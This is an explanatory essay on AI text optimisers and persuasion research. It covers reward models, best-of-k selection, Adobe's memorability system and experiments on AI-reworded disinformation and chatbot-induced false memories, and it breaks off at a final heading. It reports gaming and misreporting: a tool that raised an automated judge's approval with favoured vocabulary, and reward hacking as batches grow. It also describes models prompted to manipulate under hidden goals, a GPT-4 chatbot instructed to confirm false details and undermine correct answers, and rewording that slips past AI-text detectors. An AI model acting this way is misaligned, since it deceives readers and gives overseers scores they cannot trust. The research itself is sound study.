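# Misuse of AI systems that learn which wording changes what readers remember or believe

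## How software learns which wording works on readers

A text optimiser is software that scores a piece of writing by how readers respond to it, or by how a model predicts they will respond, and then rewrites the text to raise the score. The response might be a click, a correct answer on a memory test the next day, or a change in how strongly someone agrees with a claim. Advertisers already use such tools, and researchers have built others to study political persuasion. Someone could use one to make a lie more convincing or memorable. The tool could also introduce falsehoods its user never asked for, because the false version scored better. How likely either is depends a good deal on how the tool learns.

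### The loop

Publishers tested wording on readers well before language models could write. In an A/B test, a news site shows one headline to some visitors and another to the rest, then keeps whichever gets the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the headline was shown). Banerjee and Urminsky, who study what makes headlines engaging, describe these tests as tactical because they find the best option in one specific setting. Publishers can learn little from the result about how to word the next headline.

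A text optimiser applies what it learned from earlier texts to new ones. Its developer gathers many pairs of texts that differ in wording and as little else as possible, and records which text in each pair readers responded to more. The developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, a program that takes in a text and returns a number predicting how well it will do. A language model then writes new candidates and the reward model scores them. The developer can publish the highest-scoring text, or use reinforcement learning, in which the scores are used to retrain the language model to write high-scoring text more often. The developer can also collect new reader responses and repeat the process. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes using this method at Meta with clicks on advertisements, and the UK AI Security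 Institute has used a reward model for political persuasion. Some developers replace the human readers with a simulated audience, made up of language models that play readers and supply the feedback.

The data this software learns from is noisy. Suppose 2,000 people see each of two reminders, and 60 click on one and 68 on the other. If the two wordings were equally effective, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide nearly half the time. Developers can learn almost nothing from a single pair, so they need a great many.

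### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn "this one beat that one" into a number is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each text gets a score r, and the model sets the chance that one text beats another at

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r1 - r2))).

If two versions of a reminder have scores of 1.4 and 0.6, the difference is 0.8, and the model's predicted probability that the first version wins is 1/(1 + exp(-0.8)), or about 69%. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%.

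The developer trains the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the recorded outcomes. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. The penalty is 0.37 if the first reminder wins and 1.17 if it loses, and the correction to the scores is more than twice as large if it loses.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the same technique as chatbot developers use it, that adding a constant to every score changes none of the predictions. A score of 1.4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other texts, and all of those texts may be poor or false. Truth affects the scores only to the extent that it affected which text readers responded to.

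### Four versions of a reminder

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-k selection, which means generating k candidate texts and publishing the one with the highest score. For example, a health service might want to encourage evening walks. Its evidence is an observational study in which people who walked after dinner slept better. The study cannot show that walking caused the better sleep, since good sleepers may just have more energy for walks. The service asks for four versions of its message. The scores in this example are invented.

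| Version | Wording | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A short walk after dinner may help you sleep. | 0.9 |
| B | A short walk after dinner helps you sleep. | 1.4 |
| C | People who walk after dinner often report sleeping better. | 0.3 |
| D | Fancy a walk after dinner? It might help you sleep. | 0.6 |

The tool publishes B only because the Bradley-Terry formula gives it about a 62% chance of beating A. B changes A's "may help" to "helps", so it states as fact an effect that the study did not establish. An accuracy constraint (an instruction, check or penalty that limits the system to claims it can support) would rule out B and leave A as the winner, with a modest drop in predicted response.

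Generating more drafts makes this kind of slip more likely. If the language model leaves out "may" in one draft out of twenty, a batch of four has about an 18% chance of containing such a draft, and a batch of fifty has a 92% chance. As Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, selection can return only what the language model wrote. But a large enough batch will contain even rare errors, and the scorer will pick drafts with those errors if it overrates them.

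Statisticians call a related effect the winner's curse. The top score in a large batch is high partly because the text is good and partly because the reward model has overestimated it, and the overestimate tends to grow with the size of the batch. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers generated 60,000 summaries with a small language model, deliberately corrupted the reward model's scores at the very top of the range, and selected from batches of up to 1,000. Always picking the top-scoring summary, known as best-of-k selection, became more prone to the curse as batches grew. A gentler rule that did not always pick the top scorer did better.

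Retraining goes further because it changes the drafts the language model writes. After enough rounds, "helps" could become the normal phrasing, and an editor comparing four drafts might never see one that says "may help". Developers usually limit how far the model changes by subtracting a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the model's output moves away from that of the original. Liu and colleagues warn that without it, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving the text. The penalty limits how far the wording moves, but removing one short word, such as "may", can still change what a claim means.

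### Does "may" really cost points?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models respond to cautious wording by putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to test questions. All five favoured a flatly stated wrong answer over the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the hedge preceded the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The bias therefore persists in reward models near the top of current rankings, but these models score chatbot answers for general quality, so the result applies only by analogy to a model trained on clicks or recall.

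Language models also tend to drop limits on a claim even when no reward model chooses among their drafts, so the drafts may overstate results before any scoring begins. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 machine-written summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models they tested stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when explicitly asked to be accurate. Three of the models did so in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in machine-written summaries as in summaries written by people.

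It is much less clear whether real audiences respond worse to cautious wording. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial on 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some releases, the researchers suggested wording that matched the evidence, with "may" or "might" for observational studies and direct claims for experiments. News outlets picked up 55% of the releases in both groups. The comparison is imprecise because many releases in the control group were already cautious and press offices could refuse the suggestions. Journalists choosing stories are also a different audience from patients reading a reminder. Still, the result gives some reason to think that a tool that drops "may" could be making text less accurate while improving little beyond its own scores.

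### Clicks, memory and belief

Text optimisers may aim for engagement, memory or belief shift. Engagement covers clicks, shares and views. Memory is what readers can recall or recognise later, and a memorability score is the share of people who can do so, or a model's prediction of that share. Belief shift is the change in a reader's stated agreement with a claim, or in the probability they give it, after seeing a message. Measurements mostly do not support treating the three as stages of one process, in which text that wins attention is remembered and text that is remembered convinces.

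Tucker (2011), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, measured how about 400 video advertisements with known view counts affected people's intention to buy. For each advertisement, the study compared a random half of a group of viewers, who watched it, with the other half, who watched an unrelated one. On average, advertisements were 10% less persuasive for every million views. Tucker argues that some videos spread because they are outrageous, which doesn't make people want the product. The pattern did not hold for advertisements that drew many comments as well as views, which tended to be funny or visually appealing.

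*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reviews survey experiments in which some people judged whether headlines were accurate and others said whether they would share them. Whether a headline was true greatly affected the accuracy ratings but had very little effect on willingness to share, which depended more on whether the headline agreed with the reader's politics. A tool trained on shares would therefore get little information about which headlines were true, even though readers could have provided it if asked.

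A message can score high on memorability without being popular or persuasive. In *Long-Term Ad Memorability*, SI, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested people at least a day after they had watched a set of advertisements, and found only a slight positive correlation between an advertisement's popularity on YouTube and how well people remembered it. People can also remember a message because they object to it. In *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion on memory*, Miller, Hutson and colleagues (2023) showed American students short advertisements about abortion. One advertisement did not detectably change the attitudes of students with strong views. In a separate memory experiment, participants most convinced that their own opinions were superior had better memory for the opposing side's material, probably because they were arguing with it.

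Even a real belief shift may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots argue for real petitions and measured both support for the petition and signatures. The correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation and, in a second study, 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Supplying information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures, though it still raised signatures by 16 percentage points. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because with only eight strategies a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero, and the strategies hardly differed in their effect on signing. Still, the study undercuts the assumption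 that a tool tuned on stated opinions has also been tuned on behaviour.

When people assess misuse, they can treat a successful test of wording as evidence only about the response it measured. A higher click-through rate is not evidence that readers changed their minds, and a message with low engagement can still harm the people who read it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Changing someone's mind is not wrong in itself. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which avoids that inspection by deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define the two more exactly for machine output. Both are likely to shape what people believe, prefer or do.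 Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the reader's own decision-making.

They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation harms the process whether or not it works, because it bypasses or overrides the person's judgement. Rational persuasion doesn't harm the process but can still end badly, as when sound advice about diet sets off an eating disorder. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, as with a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body.

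A later study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), applies the distinction in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative techniques and separately measured how much people's beliefs and choices changed. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. The researchers call the effect on people "persuasive" efficacy, because a change of mind does not reveal whether good reasons or tricks produced it.

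When a text optimiser's reward model is trained on belief shift, its training data records that a text changed readers' beliefs but not how. Unless the developer adds a separate check, a misleading argument gets the same score as a sound one that changes beliefs by the same amount.

The two papers differ on whether manipulation requires intent, which matters for the walking reminder. The 2024 definition is based on the text and its likely effect, so version B could qualify as manipulative if the overstatement were serious enough to distort a decision, whatever anyone intended. The 2026 paper describes manipulation as "deliberately" getting round a person's capacity to reason, which doesn't fit well with a tool that dropped a word while raising a number. The 2024 wording is more useful for judging what happens to readers. Intent matters for assigning blame and for deciding whether something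 is disinformation, which means false or misleading claims that someone spreads in order to deceive.

### Two routes to harm

On the deliberate route, a person gives the tool a false claim to promote or an aim that readers would object to if they knew of it. This includes covert persuasion, in which the author, the purpose or the use of AI is hidden from readers. Akbulut and colleagues tested a mild form of this by giving a model a hidden goal. One version of the instructions told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and another told it to pursue the goal without inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. The model behaved manipulatively when prompted to, and conversations with it changed what participants believed and did. In deliberate misuse, the optimiser may be working exactly as its developer designed it, and a more accurate reward model would make matters worse. Safeguards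 therefore have to control who uses the tool and for what purpose, or help readers recognise what they are looking at.

Drift can occur without bad intent, when an honest user asks for a better-performing text and the score rewards a change that makes it less true. Wahi reports a case from a different field, in which software repeatedly revised the standing instructions of a language model that looked for defects. One revision raised the share of the model's explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge favoured. Precision in finding actual defects did not change. The error was harmless to readers, but it arose in the same way as the missing "may", and nobody watching only the score would have noticed it. Detecting drift requires a second measurement that the tool is not optimising, such as a check of each claim against its evidence.

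Drift can turn into deception. Suppose a tool changes "may help" to "helps", and a marketing manager notices the change and knows the evidence does not support it. If the manager publishes the line anyway because it sells, that is deception, even though the tool made the edit. Readers often cannot tell from the published text whether a claim came from drift or deception. Telling them apart requires the user's instructions, the scores and the record of edits.

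## Adobe's system for writing memorable advertisements

Researchers at Adobe and at universities in India and the United States have built a text optimiser designed to make advertisements more memorable. They trained a reward model on people's answers in a memory test, then used it to choose examples for training a language model to write new advertisements. SI and colleagues report that the new advertisements scored 44% higher for memorability than the originals, but these scores came from software. They did not test whether people remember the new advertisements any better.

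### Memorable lines from films

An earlier study of film dialogue, *You had me at hello* (2012), set the pattern for research on memorable wording. A line can become famous because of the actor or the scene, so Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the wording. They took the scripts of about 1,000 films and the lines that users of IMDb, an online film database, had listed as memorable. They matched each listed line with an unlisted line of the same length, spoken by the same character as close by in the script as possible, which gave them about 2,200 pairs. In one pair from *Jackie Brown*, the listed line is "Half a million dollars will always be missed" and the other is "I know the type, trust me on this."

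The researchers measured how unusual each line was with simple statistical models of newspaper text, which estimate how probable a sequence of words is. In about 60% of pairs, the memorable line had the less probable words. Its grammar was no stranger than its partner's, and by one measure was more ordinary. Memorable lines were also easier to use outside their original scene. They used fewer third-person pronouns, such as "she" and "they", which usually refer to someone already mentioned. They also used "a" and "an" more often and the past tense less. Advertising slogans resembled the memorable lines more than the unlisted ones, clearly in grammar but only slightly in vocabulary.

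Six people who had not seen the films picked the listed line 78% of the time on average, and about 11,300 people who later took an online version averaged 72%. The best classifier was right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wording therefore matters, but the patterns the classifier used captured only part of what people noticed. The study also did not test anyone's memory. IMDb users list lines they enjoy quoting, which are not quite the same as lines people remember.

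Cognitive scientists at MIT have since tested memory for sentences directly. According to the McGovern Institute's *MIT cognitive scientists reveal why some sentences stand out from others*, 500 people each read about 1,000 six-word sentences, some of them repeated, and pressed a button when they recognised one. People did best on sentences whose meaning was unlike that of other sentences. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98 out of 1, and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56. A sentence's overall meaning predicted its score better than the memorability of its individual words did.

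People are poor judges of this kind of memorability. *To Words and Beyond* (Clark, Arriaga and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of only 0.24 between people's guesses about which sentences are memorable and the measured scores. The readers who did well on film lines were probably recognising which lines were quotable.

### What the advertising study measured

The Adobe dataset, LAMBDA, contains 2,205 video advertisements from 276 brands. The 1,749 participants were mostly students at two universities in India. Each watched eleven advertisements, with simple questions in between to check that they were paying attention. At least a day later, they ticked the brands on a list of 20 whose advertisements they remembered seeing, and described what they recalled of each one. An advertisement's memorability score is the share of its viewers who ticked the brand. The average score was 67.5%.

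Some of those ticks will have been guesses. Researchers usually correct for guessing by checking how often people claim to recognise something they never saw. Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, use the formula

share remembered = (H - F)/(1 - F),

where H is the share of old items that people recognise and F is the share of new items that they wrongly claim to recognise. SI and colleagues report a sensitivity index, a standard measure of how well people tell old items from new ones, of about 1.85. Combined with the 67.5% average, this implies that people ticked about 8% of the brands they had not seen. The correction then lowers the average only to about 65%, so guessing is not a serious problem here.

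A more serious limitation is that the score measures memory for a brand name, so a viewer who ticks "Prudential" may remember nothing that the advertisement claimed. Georgiou and colleagues found a similar gap between recognition and recall. They had people read short stories and then either retell them or say which statements had appeared in them. When the researchers shuffled the order of the statements, people recalled much less but recognised about as much as before. With longer stories, people also tended to summarise rather than give details. A summary could lose a detail such as the "may" in a health reminder, although the study did not test qualifications of that sort.

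Familiarity with the brand, which a copywriter cannot change by rewording a script, also affects the score. Students' recall was better for brands they said they already used or had seen advertised, with a correlation of 0.53.

### Henry, the reward model

SI and colleagues named their reward model Henry, after Henry Molaison, a patient whose memory loss after brain surgery taught scientists a great deal about memory. They built it on Llama, an open language model from Meta. One component processes the video frames, while other programs transcribe the speech in each scene and describe its colours, objects and emotions in words. Henry uses the frames and text to produce a score from 0 to 99.

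Henry's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's on advertisements left out of its training. A version that used only the written descriptions reached 0.44, and one that used only the images reached 0.11. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 0.06 after the researchers gave it ten examples. Henry's correlation fell to 0.42 when the researchers tested it on 20 brands they had left out of its training.

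Whether 0.55 is a good result depends on how consistent the human scores are. The usual check is to divide the participants into two random halves, score every advertisement separately in each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. For LAMBDA, the paper reports this correlation as 0.77 in the text, 0.61 in a table comparing datasets, and 0.55 in the table of Henry's results. Henry matches human consistency if 0.55 is right and falls short if either of the other figures is. None of the three supports the introduction's claim that Henry exceeds human consistency.

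The highest figure, 0.77, is also hard to reconcile with the size of the study. On average, about eight people saw each advertisement, so each half would have had about four viewers. Groups that small could agree at 0.77 only if advertisements differed in memorability far more than the reported standard deviation of 13.6 points suggests. The figure would be more plausible if it measured agreement about whole brands, since about 60 people saw each brand's advertisements, but that is a guess. In any case, Henry learned from scores that contain a lot of chance variation.

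### Training on the high scorers

The researchers call their method for writing new advertisements SEED. They first collected 5 million advertisements from YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Snapchat. They used a small language model to clean the collection and filter out political advertisements, leaving only commercial ones. They then used Henry to score the remaining advertisements for memorability and selected those that scored above 65.

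They used the selected advertisements to train a version of Llama on two tasks together: predicting an advertisement's memorability from its content, and writing a scene-by-scene script, including the voiceover, from only a brand name, a title and a length in seconds. The model learns by imitating texts that scored well. Its own drafts don't need to be scored, as they would in reinforcement learning, and it doesn't have to produce a large batch of them, as it would for best-of-k selection.

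Selecting Henry's training advertisements for memorability greatly improved its scripts, at least by the system's own measure. After training on 2 million advertisements not filtered for memorability, Henry wrote scripts that scored 7% below the originals on average, compared with 20% above them after training on 800,000 high-scoring advertisements. The gain rose to 44% when the researchers added LAMBDA advertisements that people had actually remembered well.

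### The 44% gain

The headline figure averages three quite different results. SI and colleagues grouped the original advertisements by memorability and calculated the change for each group. They also gave GPT-4 five examples of memorable advertisements and asked it to write new ones.

| Score of the original | Change with the SEED model | Change with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 44 | +89% | +48% |
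| 44 to 65 | +31% | +18% |
| Above 65 | +12% | -13% |
| Simple average | +44% | +18% |

Most of the gain comes from advertisements that started out weak. An advertisement with a score of 35 gains 89% by reaching 66, which is about the average for the dataset. GPT-4 also improved the weak advertisements considerably without special training. More impressively, the SEED model also improved advertisements that were already memorable, while GPT-4 made them worse. Both models are now old, however, and a current general-purpose model might do much better than GPT-4.

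The simple average also gives the weak group a third of the weight. If LAMBDA's scores roughly follow a bell curve with the reported average and spread, only about 4% of advertisements score below 44 and more than half score above 65. Weighting the groups by those shares would lower the average gain to about 23%.

The scoring raises a bigger doubt because the judge was another version of Henry, trained on all of LAMBDA, including the test advertisements. It therefore shared its design and much of its training data with the version that chose the examples. If both versions overrate, say, warm family scenes, the language model will learn to write them and the judge will score them as an improvement. It is also unclear how far the researchers kept the two versions apart. They write that the version that chose the examples was not trained on the test advertisements, but in the caption to their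 diagram of the method they describe it as trained on the whole dataset.

The new advertisements also existed only as scripts, so Henry had no video to assess. When Henry used language alone, its scores for real advertisements written by people had a correlation of 0.44 with human memory. Its accuracy is unknown, and could well be lower, for scripts written by a model that had learned from the examples Henry scored highest.

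A separate test did use scores from people. The researchers measured the probability their language model assigned to real advertisements that viewers had remembered well or badly. Before the training, the model assigned about equal probability to the two kinds, but afterwards it assigned much more to the well-remembered ones. This is decent evidence that the model had learned features of memorable advertisements, though it does not show that the model's own scripts are memorable.

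Twenty non-experts and three advertising professionals read scene descriptions from the original and rewritten advertisements in pairs, and chose the more effective advertisement. They preferred the SEED model's version to the original about 60% of the time, and GPT-4's version only 42% of the time. This suggests that the SEED model did not raise its scores by writing nonsense. It is weak evidence about memory, because people are bad at predicting what others will remember. SI and colleagues acknowledge this and write that a true test would need another memory study like LAMBDA, which they considered too costly for the number of models and advertisements involved.

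### Testing rewritten text on people

Smaller memory tests are affordable. *Headlines You Won't Forget* (Meyer, Abel and Roth, 2026) studied whether news headlines become more memorable when they address the reader directly, with first- and second-person pronouns such as "we" and "you". It also examined whether a language model can insert the pronouns without changing a headline's core meaning, a question the Adobe researchers did not ask about their scripts. The three controlled experiments had 240 participants in total, about a seventh as many as LAMBDA, and produced 7,680 memory judgements, or 32 per person. That many judgements should be enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points between two wordings, but probably not a smaller one.

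Writers trust direct address more than they should. *The effect of wording on message propagation* (2014) compared pairs of Twitter messages by the same author on the same topic but in different words. Authors tended to add second-person pronouns when they reworded a message, but these did not help it spread. Proper nouns and numbers did help, though authors did not tend to add them. Third-person pronouns also went with wider spread on Twitter, whereas memorable film lines contained fewer of them, so wording that helps a message spread may not make it memorable.

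Clark and colleagues asked several language models, including GPT-4o mini, to rate the memorability of the MIT sentences. The ratings were essentially unrelated to the measured scores, even when the researchers supplied three examples. After the same models were trained on 625 of the sentences, their predictions explained 45 to 49% of the variation in the rest. A simpler statistical model, which used the distinctiveness of a sentence's meaning and the properties of its words, explained 32%. The language models are small or dated by now, so newer ones may need less help. But the finding suggests that a few hundred measured examples can be a better guide to memorability than a copywriter's intuition or a general-purpose model's ratings.

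Some developers are looking for cheaper sources of data. *Unsupervised Memorability Modeling from Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval Queries* (2026), by the group behind LAMBDA, describes a collection of recall descriptions for more than 82,000 videos, taken from Reddit threads in which people try to identify something they half remember. The collection required no laboratory test, but it covers only things that someone remembered well enough to ask about but could not name. AdExchanger's *How AI can help make ads more memorable* describes a commercial service, Memorable AI, that predicts memorability using the company's own experiments and performance data from the advertising tools of Meta, Google and Amazon. The performance data presumably measure responses such as clicks, so the service's scores may reflect more than memory.

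### Truth and the potential for misuse

No stage of the Adobe system checks whether an advertisement is true. Henry predicts whether viewers will remember the brand. The automated quality checks test whether a script is coherent, suits the brand and seems effective, so a false script can pass all of them.

One of the sample scripts that SI and colleagues published contains a false claim about Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. In the script, an advertisement about planning for old age, a financial adviser tells viewers that Medicare covers about 65% of long-term care costs and that they will need about $100,000 for the rest. Medicare generally does not pay for long-term care. The researchers had given the model only a title, a brand and a length, so it had no facts to work from, and the system had no means of catching the error. In another script, the model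 gave the gymnast Suni Lee the wrong surname. Language models often invent details when they lack facts, and without a comparison no one can say whether the memorability training made this worse.

Optimising for memory could also favour false claims. The MIT results suggest that an optimiser would be rewarded for sentences with unusual meanings, and one easy way to write an unusual sentence is to say something untrue. For example, a claim that walking cures insomnia in one night would stand out more than "A walk after dinner may help you sleep", which resembles a lot of other health advice. This remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies tested whether memorability scores favour false claims. It suggests that an accuracy constraint for this kind of tool should cover invented claims as well as missing qualifications.

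Someone who wanted to spread a memorable lie would find much of the groundwork already done, because SI and colleagues released their code and data. The dataset card, *Long Term Memorability of Advertisements (LAMBDA)*, lists 1,964 advertisements for training and 219 for testing under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The MIT sentence scores are available under the same licence. Filtering political advertisements out of the training data kept the project on its subject, but it does not restrict how others use the method.

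These resources are less useful for disinformation than they might appear. LAMBDA records how well Indian students recognised brands after watching professionally made videos, often for companies they already knew. The MIT data cover whether people recognised single six-word sentences later in the same experiment. Neither dataset records whether people could state a claim correctly several days later, which is what someone spreading a false claim would care about. They would have to run a new memory experiment on the right kind of text and audience. A company or government could run one with a few hundred participants, and a determined small group probably could too.

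Even then, the misuser would need a way to reach people, and would not know whether those people believed what they remembered. Repeating a claim can make it seem truer, but a memorability score does not measure that effect. To find out whether a system like SEED can make people believe something false, researchers would have to run the memory test that the Adobe team left out, and ask people about the claim as well as the brand.

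## Experiments on false memories and reworded falsehoods

A memorable lie is harmful mainly if people come to believe it, which can happen in at least two ways. People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They can also add a false detail to their memory of something they saw or read, then trust it because they seem to remember it. Researchers have tested whether language models strengthen either process, and have so far found little evidence that machine rewording makes a repeated falsehood more convincing. There is stronger evidence that chatbots can produce false memories, but it comes from small experiments in which researchers set the chatbots up to mislead.

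### The illusory truth effect

In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements, then rate the truth of a second list that mixes some of those statements with new ones. On average, they rate the repeated statements as truer. The usual explanation is that familiar statements take less effort to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The increase was only 0.17 for news headlines, possibly because people read headlines more warily than trivia.

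*Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports an experiment with invented headlines about COVID-19 vaccines. People who had seen anti-vaccine headlines several times rated their accuracy at 2.56 on average, compared with 2.18 among people who had seen them once. The gap is 0.33 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the headlines repeatedly would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. The gap for pro-vaccine headlines was smaller and could have been due to chance. Repetition had no detectable effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated.

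The more often people see a statement, the truer they think it is, at least for trivia. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) found this in two experiments. They showed people statements up to 9 times in one and up to 27 times in the other.

A repeated statement does not need to use the same words to have an effect. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 when the second version kept only the meaning of the first and 0.36 when it was identical. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 16 of the 366 effect sizes involved rewording, which is too little evidence to conclude that rewording strengthens the effect, but it does not seem to weaken it much. This matters for text optimisers because they routinely produce many versions of one claim, and an advertiser who shows the same reader several of them is repeating the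 claim.

### Rewording the posts of a false campaign

Some disinformation campaigns have many accounts post an identical message, a tactic known as CopyPasta. Readers may notice the copying and resent it, and platforms can filter out duplicates. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a campaign could avoid these problems by having a language model reword each copy. They call the result AIPasta.

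The researchers took real Twitter messages from two American campaigns. #StopTheSteal promoted the false claim that the 2020 presidential election was stolen, and #Plandemic claimed that a group of elites was using the coronavirus and a potential vaccine to gain money and power. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reworded the messages. The new versions had nearly the same meaning as the originals, but their vocabulary was 44% more varied.

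They then recruited 1,200 Americans and divided them into three groups. One group saw reworded posts, one saw identical posts, and a control group saw unrelated posts. Participants in the first two groups read ten posts about each campaign, seven of which repeated its message. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated how true each campaign's claims were, estimated how many people agreed with those claims, and rated how likely they were to share a post. The table gives the estimated differences between groups, with an asterisk marking those that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

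| Outcome | Reworded vs control | Identical vs control | Reworded vs identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | +0.13 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| Perceived consensus | +1.7* | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Willingness to share | -0.06 | -0.19* | +0.08 |

Neither kind of repetition detectably increased belief in the exact claim or scores on two broader measures of belief. Reworded posts did make people think that more of the public agreed with the false narrative. Identical posts also moved this estimate upwards, and the half-point gap between the two could easily be chance. The experiment therefore does not show that rewording creates a stronger impression of consensus than copying, although Dash and colleagues describe the effect as one of AIPasta "but not CopyPasta".

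People who saw identical posts became less willing to share one, while people who saw reworded posts did not. Even here, the direct comparison between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, rewording a campaign's messages would mainly keep people from becoming less willing to share them.

The researchers had expected rewording to make the persuasion less obvious, but it did not. Participants rated the intent to persuade at 5.20 out of 6 for reworded posts and 5.14 for identical ones.

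Political orientation seems to have mattered. In the control group, Republicans rated the exact claims at 3.93 out of 6 and Democrats at 2.01. Reworded posts raised Republicans' belief by 0.30 points more than Democrats' (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.603). This difference is worth following up, but the evidence for it is weak, because the researchers had not preregistered the analysis and each group contained only about 120 Republicans. They also tested whether party and familiarity altered the effects on all the outcomes, and reported only the significant results. With that many tests, a few would probably be significant by chance.

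Dash and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the danger, since real campaigns last for weeks while their participants had one short session. Their design may also have hidden an illusory truth effect, which appears most clearly when people rate new and repeated statements side by side. Both points are fair, but seven posts out of ten is a high proportion, and many participants had presumably decided years earlier whether the election was stolen. A new claim on an obscure subject could have a larger or smaller effect.

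Participants were more likely to recall the content of the reworded posts, but some people in the other group wrote only that the posts were copies, which lowered their recall scores. This makes the result less relevant to a tool that optimises memory. Rewording may help a campaign evade detection software more than it helps it influence readers, because most of the AI-text detectors the researchers tried were little better than chance at separating the reworded posts from the originals.

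### A chatbot that questions witnesses

Changing one word in a question can change what people remember. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1974 experiment in which people watched films of car accidents. Researchers later asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". The "smashed into" group estimated higher speeds and, a week later, was more likely to remember broken glass, although the film had shown none. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, and hundreds of studies have since found it with other materials.

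Elizabeth Loftus, who ran the 1974 experiment with John Palmer, has more recently worked with the MIT Media Lab to test chatbots. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of a shop robbery, then divided them into four groups of 50. The control group answered no questions at this stage. Another group filled in an online survey with 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these asked about a security camera near where the robbers dropped off their car, though they had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a script.

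A chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4 responded to the last group's answers. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details and elaborate on them. It also cast doubt on correct answers. When one participant was unsure whether any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this answer did not match the records. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

After a short break, everyone answered follow-up questions about the video, and nearly all answered again a week later. The figures are the share of the five false details that people accepted.

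| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% figure is an average of 1.82 details out of five, though the paper sometimes describes it as the share of users who were misled. The share who accepted at least one detail could be much higher. The false memories lasted, but the gap between the GPT-4 group and the control group narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group made more mistakes over time.

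Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the GPT-4 group as in the control group. They scored confidence from 0 to 3, and any answer that counted as a false memory earned at least 1. The control group averaged 0.475, so the average must have included people with no false memories as zeros. Part of the doubling therefore reflects how many people had false memories rather than how sure they were.

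The conversational format seems to have contributed little, since the scripted chatbot's results did not differ significantly from the survey's, even though participants thought they were talking to a police AI. The GPT-4 chatbot differed from the scripted one in giving feedback, and earlier research on human interviewers had found that confirming a false answer strengthens it. Some participants may also have deferred to what they took to be police records without remembering anything. The follow-up questions could not distinguish this deference from false memory, though either would be a problem for a court.

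A chatbot that asks neutral questions can help witnesses remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot take a first account from mock witnesses by asking systematic questions, and the witnesses then remembered more in a full interview with a person. The harm in the robbery study came from the researchers' instructions to the chatbot.

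### Misleading conversations about an article

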